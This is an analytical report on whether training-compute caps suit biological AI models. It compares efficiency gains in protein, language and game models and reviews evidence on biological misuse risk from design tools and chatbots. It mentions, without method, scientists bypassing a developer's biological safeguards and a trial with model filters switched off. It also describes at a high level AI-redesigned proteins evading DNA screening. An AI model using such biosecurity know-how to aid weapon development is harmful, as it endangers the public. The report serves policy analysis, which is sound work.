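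The best explanation for the fastest figures is that they measure one team's progress rather than a whole field's. A team's first successful system is rarely efficient, because the aim was to make it work, and a second attempt can quickly remove obvious waste. Such savings can't be repeated every year. The ninefold gain over GNMT may partly reflect the same effect, since researchers at Google developed both GNMT and the transformer, although Hernandez and Brown do not mark it as they mark the game results. In their data, efficiency generally improves faster over shorter periods, with the compute required halving every 16 or 17 months over four years or more, every six months over three years, every four months over one year and every 25 days over two months.

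Progress in game playing appears slower over longer periods. Hernandez and Brown cite a 2013 study by Katja Grace that covered several decades of work on chess, Go and other problems. Grace found that gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware, and advised treating even those figures as optimistic. If hardware performance doubled every two years, algorithms improved by at most about 1.4x a year. This figure doesn't measure gains in training efficiency, because the older programs did most of their computing while playing and little or none in training. Still, it suggests that the 8x gain measured between two DeepMind programs is unlikely to be the normal pace of progress in games.

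## Measured efficiency gains in biological and scientific models

Nobody appears to have published a halving time for biological models like the ones for image and language models. The best substitute is a handful of comparisons between protein language models, which imply yearly gains from none to about fourfold, depending mainly on which older model the researchers chose as the baseline. On one important task, predicting the effects of mutations, the largest models do worse than medium-sized ones, so it is hard to say how much compute a given score requires.

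Repeating the statistical method that Ho and colleagues used on text would require the training compute of many models and a score that they all share. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* lists 368 models as of June 2025, with training compute for only 147 of them. Epoch estimated many of these figures from the chips and training time that developers reported. At 90% confidence, it puts its most reliable estimates within a factor of 3 of the true value and its least reliable within a factor of 31. If two models were released two years apart, a threefold error in one model's compute would change the estimated yearly efficiency gain by a factor of 1.7 in either direction, which is as large as the yearly gain that Hernandez and Brown found for images.

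Biology also has no single, generally accepted target like AlexNet's accuracy. The closest is ProteinGym, a public collection of laboratory experiments that measure how mutations change what a protein does. Many developers report scores on it. The blogger Alex Carlin has asked whether its tests give an "early signal", meaning scores that rise steadily as models grow or train for longer. Without one, a test is a poor guide to how much compute a better method has saved.

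### Comparisons between protein language models

The ESM-2 family of protein language models, released in 2022, is the usual baseline, with versions from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. *ESM Cambrian*, from EvolutionaryScale, reports that the 600-million-parameter version of ESM C, the successor to ESM-2, rivals the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 at predicting which parts of a protein touch when it folds. But the ESM C model took 2.17 × 10^22 FLOP to train, about 1.3 times the 1.68 × 10^22 that *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives for the ESM-2 model. It needed more compute because it processed about 6.2 trillion amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, against about one trillion for ESM-2. ESM C takes less compute to run, but a cap on training compute doesn't count that.

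This pair probably understates progress. EvolutionaryScale deliberately trained its two smaller models past the most compute-efficient point, so a shorter run might have matched ESM-2 with less compute. The result also depends on the baseline. The same ESM C model approaches the performance of the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2, which would have taken about 9 × 10^22 FLOP to train if it also processed a trillion amino acids. On that estimate, ESM C used a quarter of the compute.

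*Is Bigger Always Better?* reports that AMPLIFY, a 350-million-parameter model from the Quebec research institute Mila and the drug company Amgen, beats ESM-2 on some tasks with 43 times fewer parameters and 17 times less training compute. The parameter ratio implies that the comparison is with the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. The models came out two years apart, so the compute saving averages 4.1x a year.

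The 15-billion version is a generous baseline for AMPLIFY, however. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the 650-million version of ESM-2 predicts the effects of mutations better. That version took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP to train, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each amino acid. By the same rule and Mila's 17-fold ratio, AMPLIFY took about 5 × 10^21, or roughly a third more. In separate tests of mutation effects, *Structure-Aligned Protein Language Model* (2025) reports that AMPLIFY performed comparably to an ESM-2 model almost twice its size, which fits the 650-million version. AMPLIFY has fewer parameters than that version but took no less compute to train.

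An apparent efficiency gain can also come from comparing two models of the same family and year. The 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model used 23 times less compute than the 15-billion-parameter one and scored better on predicting mutation effects. A developer who used the smaller model's recipe to match the larger one in 2023 could have claimed a 23-fold gain in a year without inventing anything.

Cheng and colleagues, at the Chinese company BioMap Research and Tsinghua University, made the most careful comparison. They trained more than 300 models to learn how best to divide compute between a model's size and its training data. Their 7.2-billion-parameter model used 15% less training compute than ProGen2-xlarge, a protein generator. It produced more varied proteins, and a structure-prediction program gave their folds a higher average confidence score (78.7 against 74.3). Their 10.7-billion-parameter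 model used the same training compute as the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 and did better on seven of eight tasks, usually by a small margin. For example, its accuracy at sorting proteins by fold was 0.72, against 0.69 for ESM-2.

Even these results may owe more to data than to the new way of dividing compute. Cheng and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on about four times as much data as the 10.7-billion-parameter one, using the same compute. The two did almost equally well on unfamiliar proteins, with perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about each amino acid, where lower is better) of 10.33 and 10.21. Both learned from a larger and more varied collection of proteins than ESM-2 had, which may explain much of the improvement.

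The table converts the comparisons into yearly factors, assuming two years between the models in each pair. A factor below 1 means the later model used more compute.

| Later model | Earlier model | Compared on | Later model's compute | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 7.2 billion parameters | ProGen2-xlarge | Quality of generated proteins | 15% less | At least 1.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 10.7 billion | ESM-2, 3 billion | Eight tasks | The same | At least 1.0 |
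| ESM C, 600 million | ESM-2, 3 billion | Contacts within a protein | 1.3 times more | 0.9 |
| AMPLIFY, 350 million | ESM-2, 15 billion | Several tasks | 17 times less | 4.1 |
| AMPLIFY, 350 million | ESM-2, 650 million | Mutation effects | About 1.4 times more | 0.9 |

The first two factors are minimums because the later model did better as well as using no more compute. Nobody can easily say how much better in terms of compute. Cheng and colleagues found that the loss of a protein model that learns by filling in hidden amino acids falls with compute C as

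L = 10.1 × C^(−0.034)

The exponent is so small that doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 2.3%. A new method that lowers the loss by 5% has the same effect as using 4.5 times as much compute. Small differences between two models' losses therefore produce large differences in measured efficiency, and small errors in the losses would too.

Some published claims are much larger. Valence Labs' *Tackling protein language model training* reports that a group at the drug company Genentech trained a model in 24 GPU-hours (one chip running for a day) that predicted mutation effects about as well as a 3-billion-parameter ESM model trained for more than 15,000 times as long. Spread over two years, that would be a gain of more than 120x a year, but the result is better evidence that small models can do this task than that algorithms improved that fast. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*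 (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) reports that a 35-million-parameter model reached perplexity comparable to that of the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 and even xTrimoPGLM-100B. Perplexity is an unreliable basis for such claims, as the review *protein lms* (arogozhnikov, 2026) points out, because a model's ranking depends heavily on how closely the test proteins resemble its training data.

Developers chose most of these pairs themselves, which tends to inflate the rate. They can pick an oversized baseline, emphasise the tasks on which their model does best, and leave out the compute they spent on experiments. For example, Cheng and colleagues' figures exclude the compute used to train the hundreds of smaller models from which they found their recipe. Some developers also copy a rival's scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the test, and arogozhnikov questions this practice in the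 case of a model called Ankh3.

A model that uses few parameters at a time can still take a great deal of compute to train. *ProtLingo* (2026) describes a protein model designed this way, which ranks first on a score that rewards using few parameters, but larger conventional models generally had the best results in the same tests. The comparisons that count operations and use a sensible baseline show little or no reduction in compute between 2022 and 2024, though they come from three teams, none of which was trying to measure a trend.

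### Data as the limiting factor

The slow gains in compute may partly reflect a shortage of varied data. A standard set of protein sequences contains about 15 billion amino acids, so a model that trains on 200 billion goes through the set 13 times. When Cheng and colleagues did this and enlarged their models from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, those that predict the next amino acid showed diminishing returns, while those that fill in hidden amino acids began to memorise the training set and did worse on new proteins. Adding sequences from metagenomics, the mass sequencing of DNA from samples such as soil or seawater, raised the total to 194 billion amino acids and largely solved the problem.

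Protein models and language models also differ in how best to use extra compute. With ten times more compute, a language model developer would usually make both the model and its training data about three times larger. For protein models that fill in hidden amino acids, Cheng and colleagues recommend a model six times larger and only 70% more data. Protein models that predict the next amino acid scale more like language models, with a model about four times larger and three times the data.

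Their formulas give a rough idea of when the data would run out. At 10^24 FLOP, the starting cap proposed by Scher and colleagues, the first kind of model would use about 670 billion distinct amino acids and the second about 1.7 trillion. Cheng and colleagues estimate that several large databases, combined and with near-duplicates removed, hold at least 600 billion. A developer training at the cap would therefore need close to all the known varied sequences, or far more than are known. These figures are a long extrapolation, since the largest runs behind the formulas used 10^21 FLOP.

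Training protein models on more sequences may not help much. In *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data*, researchers trained a series of models on yearly snapshots of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. They found no sign that predictions of protein function had stopped improving, but the gains were uneven, and models trained on newer snapshots were sometimes worse. According to arogozhnikov's account, extra data helped most for proteins with many known relatives, and for one protein family a set of laboratory measurements could replace a decade of collecting natural sequences. For that family, the measurements had the same effect as an efficiency gain.

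Efficiency trends should be much easier to measure in weather forecasting than in biology, because forecasters can check every prediction against the real weather within days and have long agreed on how to score it. AI weather models learn mainly from reconstructions of past weather, which gain only one year of data each year. Simulations based on the known equations of the atmosphere can supply extra training data, much as self-play does for Go. Developers usually advertise the savings in producing a forecast, compared with running a physical simulation on a supercomputer. Those savings don't show how fast training compute is falling.

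### Whether larger models do better

In language models, loss and usefulness mostly improve together, so it makes sense to ask how much compute a given loss requires. In protein models, a lower loss does not always mean a more useful model. Hou and colleagues report that the 650-million- and 3-billion-parameter versions of ESM-2 predict mutation effects better than the 15-billion version. The 3-billion version of xTrimoPGLM likewise beats the 10-billion and 100-billion versions, and the 1-billion and 3-billion versions of ProGen3, a newer generative model, beat the 10-billion and 46-billion versions. The order's threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have covered xTrimoPGLM-100B but not the 3-billion version, which predicts mutation effects better.

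Their explanation depends on how these models predict the effects of mutations. A protein language model assigns a probability to each possible amino acid at each position in a protein. Researchers compare the probability of the mutated protein with that of the natural one, and treat a large drop as a sign that the mutation is harmful. A larger model has a lower loss, which means that it gives higher probabilities to the natural amino acids. At the extreme, it gives them nearly all the probability and cannot rank mutations well, because nearly every mutation looks harmful. A very small model also ranks mutations poorly, because it spreads probability so evenly across the amino acids that nearly every mutation looks harmless.

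Hou and colleagues compared the models' predictions for PTEN, a human protein that suppresses tumours, with experiments on cell growth and protein stability. The 150-million-parameter ESM-2 did best, with correlations of 0.55 for cell growth and 0.46 for stability. The smallest version, with 8 million parameters, and the largest, with 15 billion, both stayed below 0.3. Across 154 experiments, predictions were best when the model gave natural amino acids an average probability of about 0.3. ESM-2 models of all sizes did about equally well when their average was near that value.

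This makes the compute requirement for such a task hard to define. If performance rises with compute and then falls, no amount of compute will reach a score above the peak until someone finds a better method or better data. The requirement then drops from infinite to some modest number, which no halving time can describe. ProSST, the present leader on ProteinGym, may be an example. According to arogozhnikov, it reads a protein's three-dimensional structure along with its sequence and does best at about 110 million parameters, far below the size of the largest sequence models. It trained on 18.8 million structures from a database of AlphaFold's predictions. Its training compute doesn't include the compute AlphaFold used to produce them, just as a distilled language model's training compute doesn't include that of the larger model it learned from.

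Scale still helps with other tasks. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) argues, mainly on the evidence that their loss keeps falling, that protein models remain undertrained and would gain substantially from more compute. Hou and colleagues' results weaken that argument, since lower loss makes the largest models overconfident. EvolutionaryScale's evidence is stronger because it concerns a useful ability, predicting contacts within a protein. The company found that these predictions improved steadily with compute up to the 6-billion-parameter ESM C, which took 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP to train and beat every version of ESM-2 by a wide margin. EvolutionaryScale developed ESM C, so it has an interest in this result, but the model's weights are public and others can check it.

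*Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* reports laboratory tests of proteins generated by the ProGen3 models, in which larger models produced working proteins from a much wider range of families. The larger models' predictions of mutation effects also improved more after further training on laboratory data. The decline that Hou and colleagues describe may therefore apply mainly to models that have seen only natural sequences. This matters for a compute cap because a large model trained further on scarce laboratory data could be more capable than its size or the data alone would suggest.

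DNA models show a similar split between tasks. *Benchmarking DNA foundation models for genomic and genetic tasks* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) compared five general DNA models with tools trained to predict laboratory measurements of how genomes work. In a test of identifying DNA variants that probably change a gene's activity, the best general model scored 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The purpose-built tools Enformer and AlphaGenome scored 0.77 and 0.80. A general model did best at separating disease-causing variants from common ones, scoring 0.73 against 0.69 for Enformer.

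Feng and colleagues also say in their summary that the general models trail in predicting gene expression, but in their results the best of them slightly outperforms Enformer, with a correlation of 0.137 compared with 0.129. Both correlations are very weak. They tested the general models without adapting them to each task, which probably held the models back, and they did not compare training compute. The study is therefore evidence that the kind of training data matters a great deal, but it can't show which approach uses compute more efficiently.

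### Growth in the compute that developers use

Developers of biological models have nevertheless kept using more compute. Epoch AI tracked the four models with the most training compute at each date and found that this compute grew 3.7x a year for protein language models after May 2021, and 2.2x a year for specialised models, such as AlphaFold, after May 2022. The largest protein language models used about ten times more compute than the largest specialised ones. Villalobos and Atanasov, who work on Epoch's data, describe rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021 and a notable slowdown since.

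These rates are uncertain because Epoch had only 18 protein language models and 17 specialised ones after filtering. The ranges are 2.0x to 6.0x a year for protein language models and 1.1x to 7.4x for specialised ones. When Epoch followed the top ten models at each date instead of the top four, specialised models had the higher rate instead, at 4.3x a year compared with 2.7x for protein language models. A trend with a slowdown fitted the data slightly better than a steady one, but the difference was so small that the result changed when Epoch resampled the data. Epoch doubts that missing models explain the slowdown, since a very large model would probably have attracted attention.

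The 3.7x is annual growth in the compute used, not a gain in efficiency, though it is close to the efficiency gains measured for language. At that rate, the largest models would go from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half years, and so reach a cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP even if algorithms never improved.

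## How much training compute dangerous biological capability needs

The case for separate rules in biology assumes that a model trained with far less compute than a leading chatbot can be dangerous. Whether that is true depends on how the model would help an attacker. AI could contribute to a biological weapon by giving advice or by designing something new, and these need very different amounts of compute.

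General-purpose models can explain published methods, plan work and suggest why an experiment failed, which might let people without training do what now takes an expert. Biological design tools propose proteins or genomes that may not exist in nature. Epoch AI reports that the largest training runs for models built for biology still use about 100 times less compute than those for the leading general-purpose models. This difference in scale is one reason to assess the two kinds of model separately, as Peppin and colleagues did in their review.

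The routes would also help different people. The National Academies note that misusing today's biological tools takes some expertise, so design tools mainly extend what trained people can do, while advice would help novices most. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts still disagree about which group AI helps more.

### Compute used by well-known biological models

Among the biological models in Epoch AI's 2026 survey that had training compute figures, compute ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. An A100 chip running at its rated speed performs 10^17 FLOP in about five minutes. The table compares some of the best-known models with three thresholds: 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues; 10^23, the biological threshold in the revoked American order; and 10^24, the treaty's cap. Figures marked "size and data" in the last column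 are rough estimates that assume six operations per parameter for each amino acid or DNA letter in training.

| Model | Purpose | Training compute (FLOP) | Position | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | Protein language model | About 4 × 10^21 | Below 10^22 | Size and data |
| RoseTTAFold | Predicts protein structure | Under 6 × 10^21 | Below 10^22 | Chips and training time |
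| ESM3, smallest version | Protein language model | About 6.5 × 10^21 | Below 10^22 | Size and data (Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24) |
| Evo | Genome language model | About 1.3 × 10^22 | Between 10^22 and 10^23 | Size and data |
| ProtT5-XXL, Nucleotide Transformer | Protein and DNA language models | 10^22 or more | Above 10^22 | Epoch AI |
| ESM-2, 15 billion parameters | Protein language model | About 9 × 10^22 | Between 10^22 and 10^23 | Size and data |
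| AlphaFold 3 | Predicts structures of proteins and complexes | Probably 10^23 or less | Near or below 10^23 | Tenfold gap between model types |
| ESM C, 6 billion parameters | Protein language model | 2.37 × 10^23 | Between 10^23 and 10^24 | EvolutionaryScale |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Protein language model | About 6 × 10^23 | Between 10^23 and 10^24 | Epoch AI |
| ESM3, largest version | Protein language model | 4.5 × 10^23 to 10^24 | Up to 10^24 | Size and data; Hopkins |
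| Evo 2 | Genome language model | 7 × 10^22 or more, perhaps above 10^24 | Uncertain | Size, with the amount of data assumed |

The figure for Evo comes from Arc Institute's *Evo* (2024), which reports that the model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on more than 300 billion DNA letters. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, so training it on the same amount of DNA once would have taken about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, and training it on 4 trillion letters about 10^24 FLOP. The AlphaFold 3 figure is an inference from Epoch AI's finding that the largest specialised models use about a tenth as much compute as the largest protein language models.

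Only Evo 2 and the largest ESM3 might reach a 10^24 cap. A 10^23 cap would also cover xTrimoPGLM-100B and the largest ESM C. RoseTTAFold falls below both caps, and the protein design tool RFdiffusion combines it with a second type of model. The compute needed for structure prediction can also fall quickly. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, reports that the open-source model Boltz-1 appeared six months after AlphaFold 3, used a quarter of the compute and has comparable abilities.

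The biological models in the table are small, but the table is not evidence that small models are dangerous. Predicting a protein's shape helps in making medicines and could, in principle, help someone cause harm, but most of these models have never been linked to a harmful result.

### What design tools have done

The National Academies assessed three possible misuses of AI, from easiest to hardest: designing a toxin or other single molecule, making an existing pathogen more harmful, and designing a new virus. They concluded in 2025 that available tools could already design toxins and redesign known ones. They expected any harm to stay local because toxins, unlike viruses, do not spread from person to person.

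This is the best evidence that a small model can be dangerous, since tools that design single proteins or small molecules generally use little compute. In a related demonstration from chemistry, researchers took a tool designed to make molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the National Academies describe the resulting chemicals only as predicted to be toxic. To turn one into a usable weapon, someone would still have to make it, test it and find a way to deliver it.

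The software that screens synthetic DNA orders can also miss proteins redesigned with AI tools. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, screening software missed some of these proteins, and its developers then updated it to catch more. The study found a weakness in one safeguard, and a missed sequence may not produce a working protein.

The team behind Evo adapted the model to a virus that infects bacteria and used it to generate 302 new versions, 16 of which worked in the laboratory, according to Teran. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the first use of generative AI to design a whole genome. If the team started from the original Evo, training the base model took only about 10^22 FLOP.

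To succeed, the team also had to train the base model further on material specific to that virus, write suitable prompts and filter the results. About 95% of the chosen designs still failed, and only laboratory tests could show which ones worked. Evo learned from the genomes of bacteria and similar single-celled organisms, so the result is weak evidence about viruses that infect people. But it shows that a model well below the 10^24 cap can help produce a new virus that replicates, given a suitable starting point and a way to test the designs.

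The National Academies wrote earlier in 2025 that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. That statement now needs qualifying for viruses that infect bacteria. Their formal conclusion still stands because it was narrower, covering only the ability to design and then build something that could spread and cause an epidemic or pandemic. The Evo result is far from showing that ability.

Some assessments of the risk are more pessimistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that some models can design new pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. It also cites a study by Webster and colleagues, who judged that 23% of the highest-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, or about one in seven of all the highest-performing tools. But these ratings describe what a tool might be used for, and they depend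 partly on how easy it is to obtain. A pathogen design that looks more harmful on a computer may also not work when built.

### What holds design tools back

The National Academies give two main reasons why design tools fall short of designing pandemic threats, and neither is a shortage of compute. One is a lack of data. To design a dangerous virus, a model would have to predict the virus's structure, severity and ability to spread from its genetic sequence. These properties arise from many interacting features of the virus and its host, and scientists have recorded far more sequences than measurements of what the sequences do.

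The main public archive holds more than 15 million sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but researchers have measured relevant properties for only a small fraction of them. AlphaFold had an easier problem because it predicted protein structures themselves, and researchers had spent decades determining about 200,000 structures and depositing them in a shared database. General protein databases contain little about viruses. About 2% of entries in UniProtKB, one of the largest, are viral, according to Epoch AI, and only some of those come from known pathogens.

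Gene therapy is a useful comparison because its developers have unusually good data for redesigning viruses. They use a family of viruses that can't reproduce on their own to carry genes into patients' cells, and they have datasets linking the viruses' sequences to the types of cell they enter. Even so, according to the National Academies, nobody can yet design a virus that reaches a chosen cell type in one attempt. Developers use AI to generate many candidates and then test them repeatedly. An attacker working with a less-studied virus would have worse data and fewer opportunities to test.

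Teran describes a similar result for viruses. On a benchmark called EVEREST, small tools built for viruses generally predicted the effects of mutations better than larger models such as Evo 2. The larger models were tested without further training on viral sequences, so the comparison may understate what they could do. Still, a compute threshold that separated the two groups would catch the larger models, which were generally the weaker predictors.

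The other obstacle is the physical work of building and testing the designs. The National Academies describe this work as a bottleneck that better models do not remove, although better predictions could reduce the number of designs that need testing.

Researchers interviewed for Teran's scan in late 2025 disagreed about how firm the data limit is. Some thought the necessary data already exist and models only need to become capable enough to connect them, while others considered the data too messy and incomplete for major advances. This matters for a compute cap because, if the first group is right, a better algorithm or a larger training run could produce a dangerous ability without any new experiments. A well-chosen dataset matters more than either if the second group is right.

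The National Academies side mostly with the sceptics. They recommend an "if-then" strategy, in which officials watch for particular datasets and test models for new abilities when those appear. They also list changes that should cause concern: accurate prediction of how well a pathogen spreads, design of complete infectious agents that can replicate, designs that need almost no laboratory testing, and much better automated laboratories. The viruses designed with Evo are a limited step towards designing complete infectious agents. Automated laboratories have also made some progress. According to Teran, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in one, in a project with the company Ginkgo Bioworks, but such laboratories still handle fixed workflows and can't do the range of tasks a human researcher can.

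### What general-purpose models add

Researchers have studied the advice route more directly, because they can compare people who have a chatbot with people who don't. The early results were mostly reassuring. In the studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed, 45 people in a RAND Corporation exercise and 100 in an OpenAI one did not produce significantly better plans or answers with a language model than with the internet alone. The studies were small, most relied on the same contractor, and none tested whether anybody could carry out the work.

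Since then, models have improved sharply on written tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory work. Anthropic ran an uplift study, which compares people's performance with and without AI, and found that a model without safeguards helped substantially on tasks chosen to stand in for acquiring a biological weapon.

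*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of practical ability, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that stand in for producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a disabled one of the kind used in gene therapy. Half of the participants could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

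Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the results are compatible with AI making success anywhere from four times less likely to 2.6 times more likely. Among the individual tasks, growing cells showed the clearest sign of a benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days earlier.

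When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing the main result, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparison. People with AI were ahead of the internet group at 21 of 22 recorded steps. But the models often gave incorrect answers on the task that required specific DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

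The trial therefore doesn't support the claim that mid-2025 models let novices do this work, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. The setting was easier than real life because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials that an attacker would have to obtain, but harder because they had only eight weeks and no human help. Models were more capable a year later, and Hong and colleagues warn that the benefit may change as models and their users improve.

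Developers have since become more cautious. During 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra biological safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence of the dangerous ability and was acting as a precaution, and Anthropic said it could not rule the ability out. In April 2026, according to Teran, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI that GPT-5.5, could give meaningful help to users with some technical background, but not the equivalent of expert help in developing new catastrophic weapons. Anthropic described the catastrophic risk remaining after its safeguards as "very low but not negligible".

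These judgements come from companies assessing their own products, and they rest on tests that outsiders mostly can't see. Companies could overstate the danger, because a warning also advertises a model's ability, or understate it, because a finding of high risk makes the model more expensive to release. Concern has also grown outside the companies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an expert consensus from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which warned that improving models are lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. None of this measures what a novice can do in a laboratory with a 2026 model.

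Safeguards add a further complication, because they can keep users from getting everything a model is able to do. The Congressional Research Service describes a September 2026 Anthropic report on working scientists who had bypassed the company's biological safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm, so the report is evidence about how well the safeguards hold rather than about attackers.

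Any help these models give comes from the top of the compute range, at around a hundred times the draft's cap. Nobody has published a series of trials showing how much models help novices at different levels of training compute, so the level at which their advice becomes dangerous is unknown. The weak results with earlier models are the only indication that it isn't very low.

### Large models that use small tools

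The two routes are starting to merge. General-purpose AI agents can now run specialised biological tools for a user who only describes the goal in ordinary language. According to Teran, by spring 2026 general coding agents had made the software for these tools more accessible than the dedicated scientific agents of mid-2025 had, and could also write new tools. In April 2026 OpenAI gave a limited group of partners access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

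Such a combination could be more dangerous than either part, because the small tool supplies abilities that the large model lacks, and the large model supplies some of the expertise needed to use the tool. Neither model's training compute measures what the pair can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that most evaluations examine one tool at a time, so they may misjudge a workflow that uses several.

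The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little research on how much chat interfaces help inexperienced people use biological tools, and says the effect on overall risk is unclear. Some of the experts Teran interviewed had noticed a pause in efforts to connect leading language models to outside biological tools, perhaps because Anthropic and OpenAI had become more careful. Others complained that safeguards often blocked harmless research.

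If an attacker needs a leading general-purpose model to operate a small biological design tool, capping the large model's training compute also reduces the danger from the small tool. This protection weakens as agents take less compute to train, and it doesn't apply to people who can already run the tools themselves.

### Which dangers small models have been shown to pose

Small biological models are already dangerous in the sense that they can help design harmful molecules. Some tools for this work take less than 10^22 FLOP to train, but the threat is probably local, and the user still has to make and test the molecule. For virus design, the claim that small models are dangerous is partly true. A model that may have taken little more than 10^22 FLOP to train helped specialists with a laboratory produce working viruses, though these infect bacteria.

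No one has shown how much training compute an AI tool would need to design a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, the danger that most worries supporters of a biological cap. The National Academies found no tool that could do this at any level of compute, and nothing published since then demonstrates one. The evidence on whether AI advice helps novices comes from models trained with about a hundred times the compute the draft's cap allows, and the best trial found no clear benefit even from those.

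The lack of a demonstration is less reassuring here than it would be in most fields. Researchers can't simply build a dangerous pathogen to check whether a model's design works, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even publishing studies of AI help with weapons may risk breaching security laws or international treaties. Researchers usually test harmless substitutes, and some results stay secret. The public evidence could therefore miss a real danger, or suggest a false one if the substitute task is poor.

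The amount of compute that a pandemic-capable design tool would need is unknown, and it may not be small. Once the right measurements were available, AlphaFold, a specialised model, solved a problem that had resisted other methods for decades, with far less training compute than a leading chatbot uses. This suggests that new data could also make a dangerous design tool possible with relatively little compute.

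## What one falling cap would do in each domain

Suppose governments adopt the 10^24 FLOP cap proposed by Scher and colleagues and divide it by three every year. The draft treaty contains no such schedule, so this is only an illustration. The cap would be 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years and 4.1 × 10^21 after five. The effect on each domain would depend on how fast its algorithms improved over the same years.

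One way to compare domains is to ask how much computation a developer would have needed on the treaty's first day to train the best model that the law allows today. Call this the effective allowance. With C0, g and r again standing for the starting cap, the yearly gain in efficiency and the yearly cut in the cap, the effective allowance after t years is

A(t) = C0 × (g/r)^t

The table uses r = 3 and the yearly gains that researchers have measured, and it assumes that those gains continue for five years.

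| Domain | Yearly gain g | Effective allowance after five years | Change from the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein language models, if efficiency does not improve | 1.0 | 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 243 times tighter |
| Image recognition, direct comparison | 1.7 | 5.5 × 10^22 | 18 times tighter |
| Image recognition, statistical estimate | 2.5 | 4.0 × 10^23 | 2.5 times tighter |
| Text, loss on standard collections | 2.7 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.7 times tighter |
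| Protein language models, fastest comparison | 4.1 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 4.8 times looser |
| Language models, scores on benchmarks | 6 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 32 times looser |
| Go | 8 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 135 times looser |

The 1.7 is a rounded figure, and the table uses the exact rate for a halving time of 16 months.

Suppose the cap starts at a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute and falls threefold each year. If algorithmic efficiency improves 6x a year, the central estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues, a developer could lawfully match DeepSeek-V3 after about 19 months. After five years, the best lawful language model would be one that would have needed about ten times DeepSeek-V3's compute when the cap took effect. At 2.7x a year, efficiency would improve more slowly than the cap fell, so a developer could never lawfully match DeepSeek-V3. Even for language models, which researchers have studied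 most, the evidence doesn't settle whether a threefold annual cut is too fast or too slow.

### Who bears the errors

If the cap falls faster than a domain's algorithms improve, researchers in that domain, such as a hospital group working on medical scans, would be legally limited to weaker models each year. If governments also divided the draft's 10^22 FLOP monitoring line by three each year, it would reach 4.1 × 10^19 after five years. Sixteen H100s can perform that many operations in about 45 minutes, so a group with one small server would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors for a training run that took a morning.

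If the cap falls more slowly than algorithms improve, the public bears the risk. This error is also harder to notice than a cap that is too tight, because researchers who are refused permission will complain, but nobody complains about a loose cap until somebody trains a dangerous model. A loose cap does no harm in Go, where a 135-fold larger allowance would only produce a better Go program.

Small errors in the rate also compound. If efficiency improves 6x a year but the cap falls only threefold, the effective allowance doubles every year and would be 32 times too large after five years. Officials could limit the error by revising the cap annually, if they could measure the latest year's gain accurately. Published estimates for language models still range from 1x to 50x a year, even though they draw on several years of data.

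Pilz and colleagues distinguish the performance effect of improving efficiency from its access effect, the spread of a given capability to more people. A cap that falls as fast as efficiency improves cancels the performance effect, because the best lawful model stays as capable as it was when the cap took effect. No cap can cancel the access effect, because the number of operations a capability requires depends on algorithms, not on the law.

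If both r and g are 3, a training run at the cap needs 243 times fewer operations after five years. Pilz and colleagues also report that the computing performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, a run at the cap would by then cost about 1,400 times less than on the first day. Many more developers could afford to train the best lawful model, or a forbidden one ten times larger.

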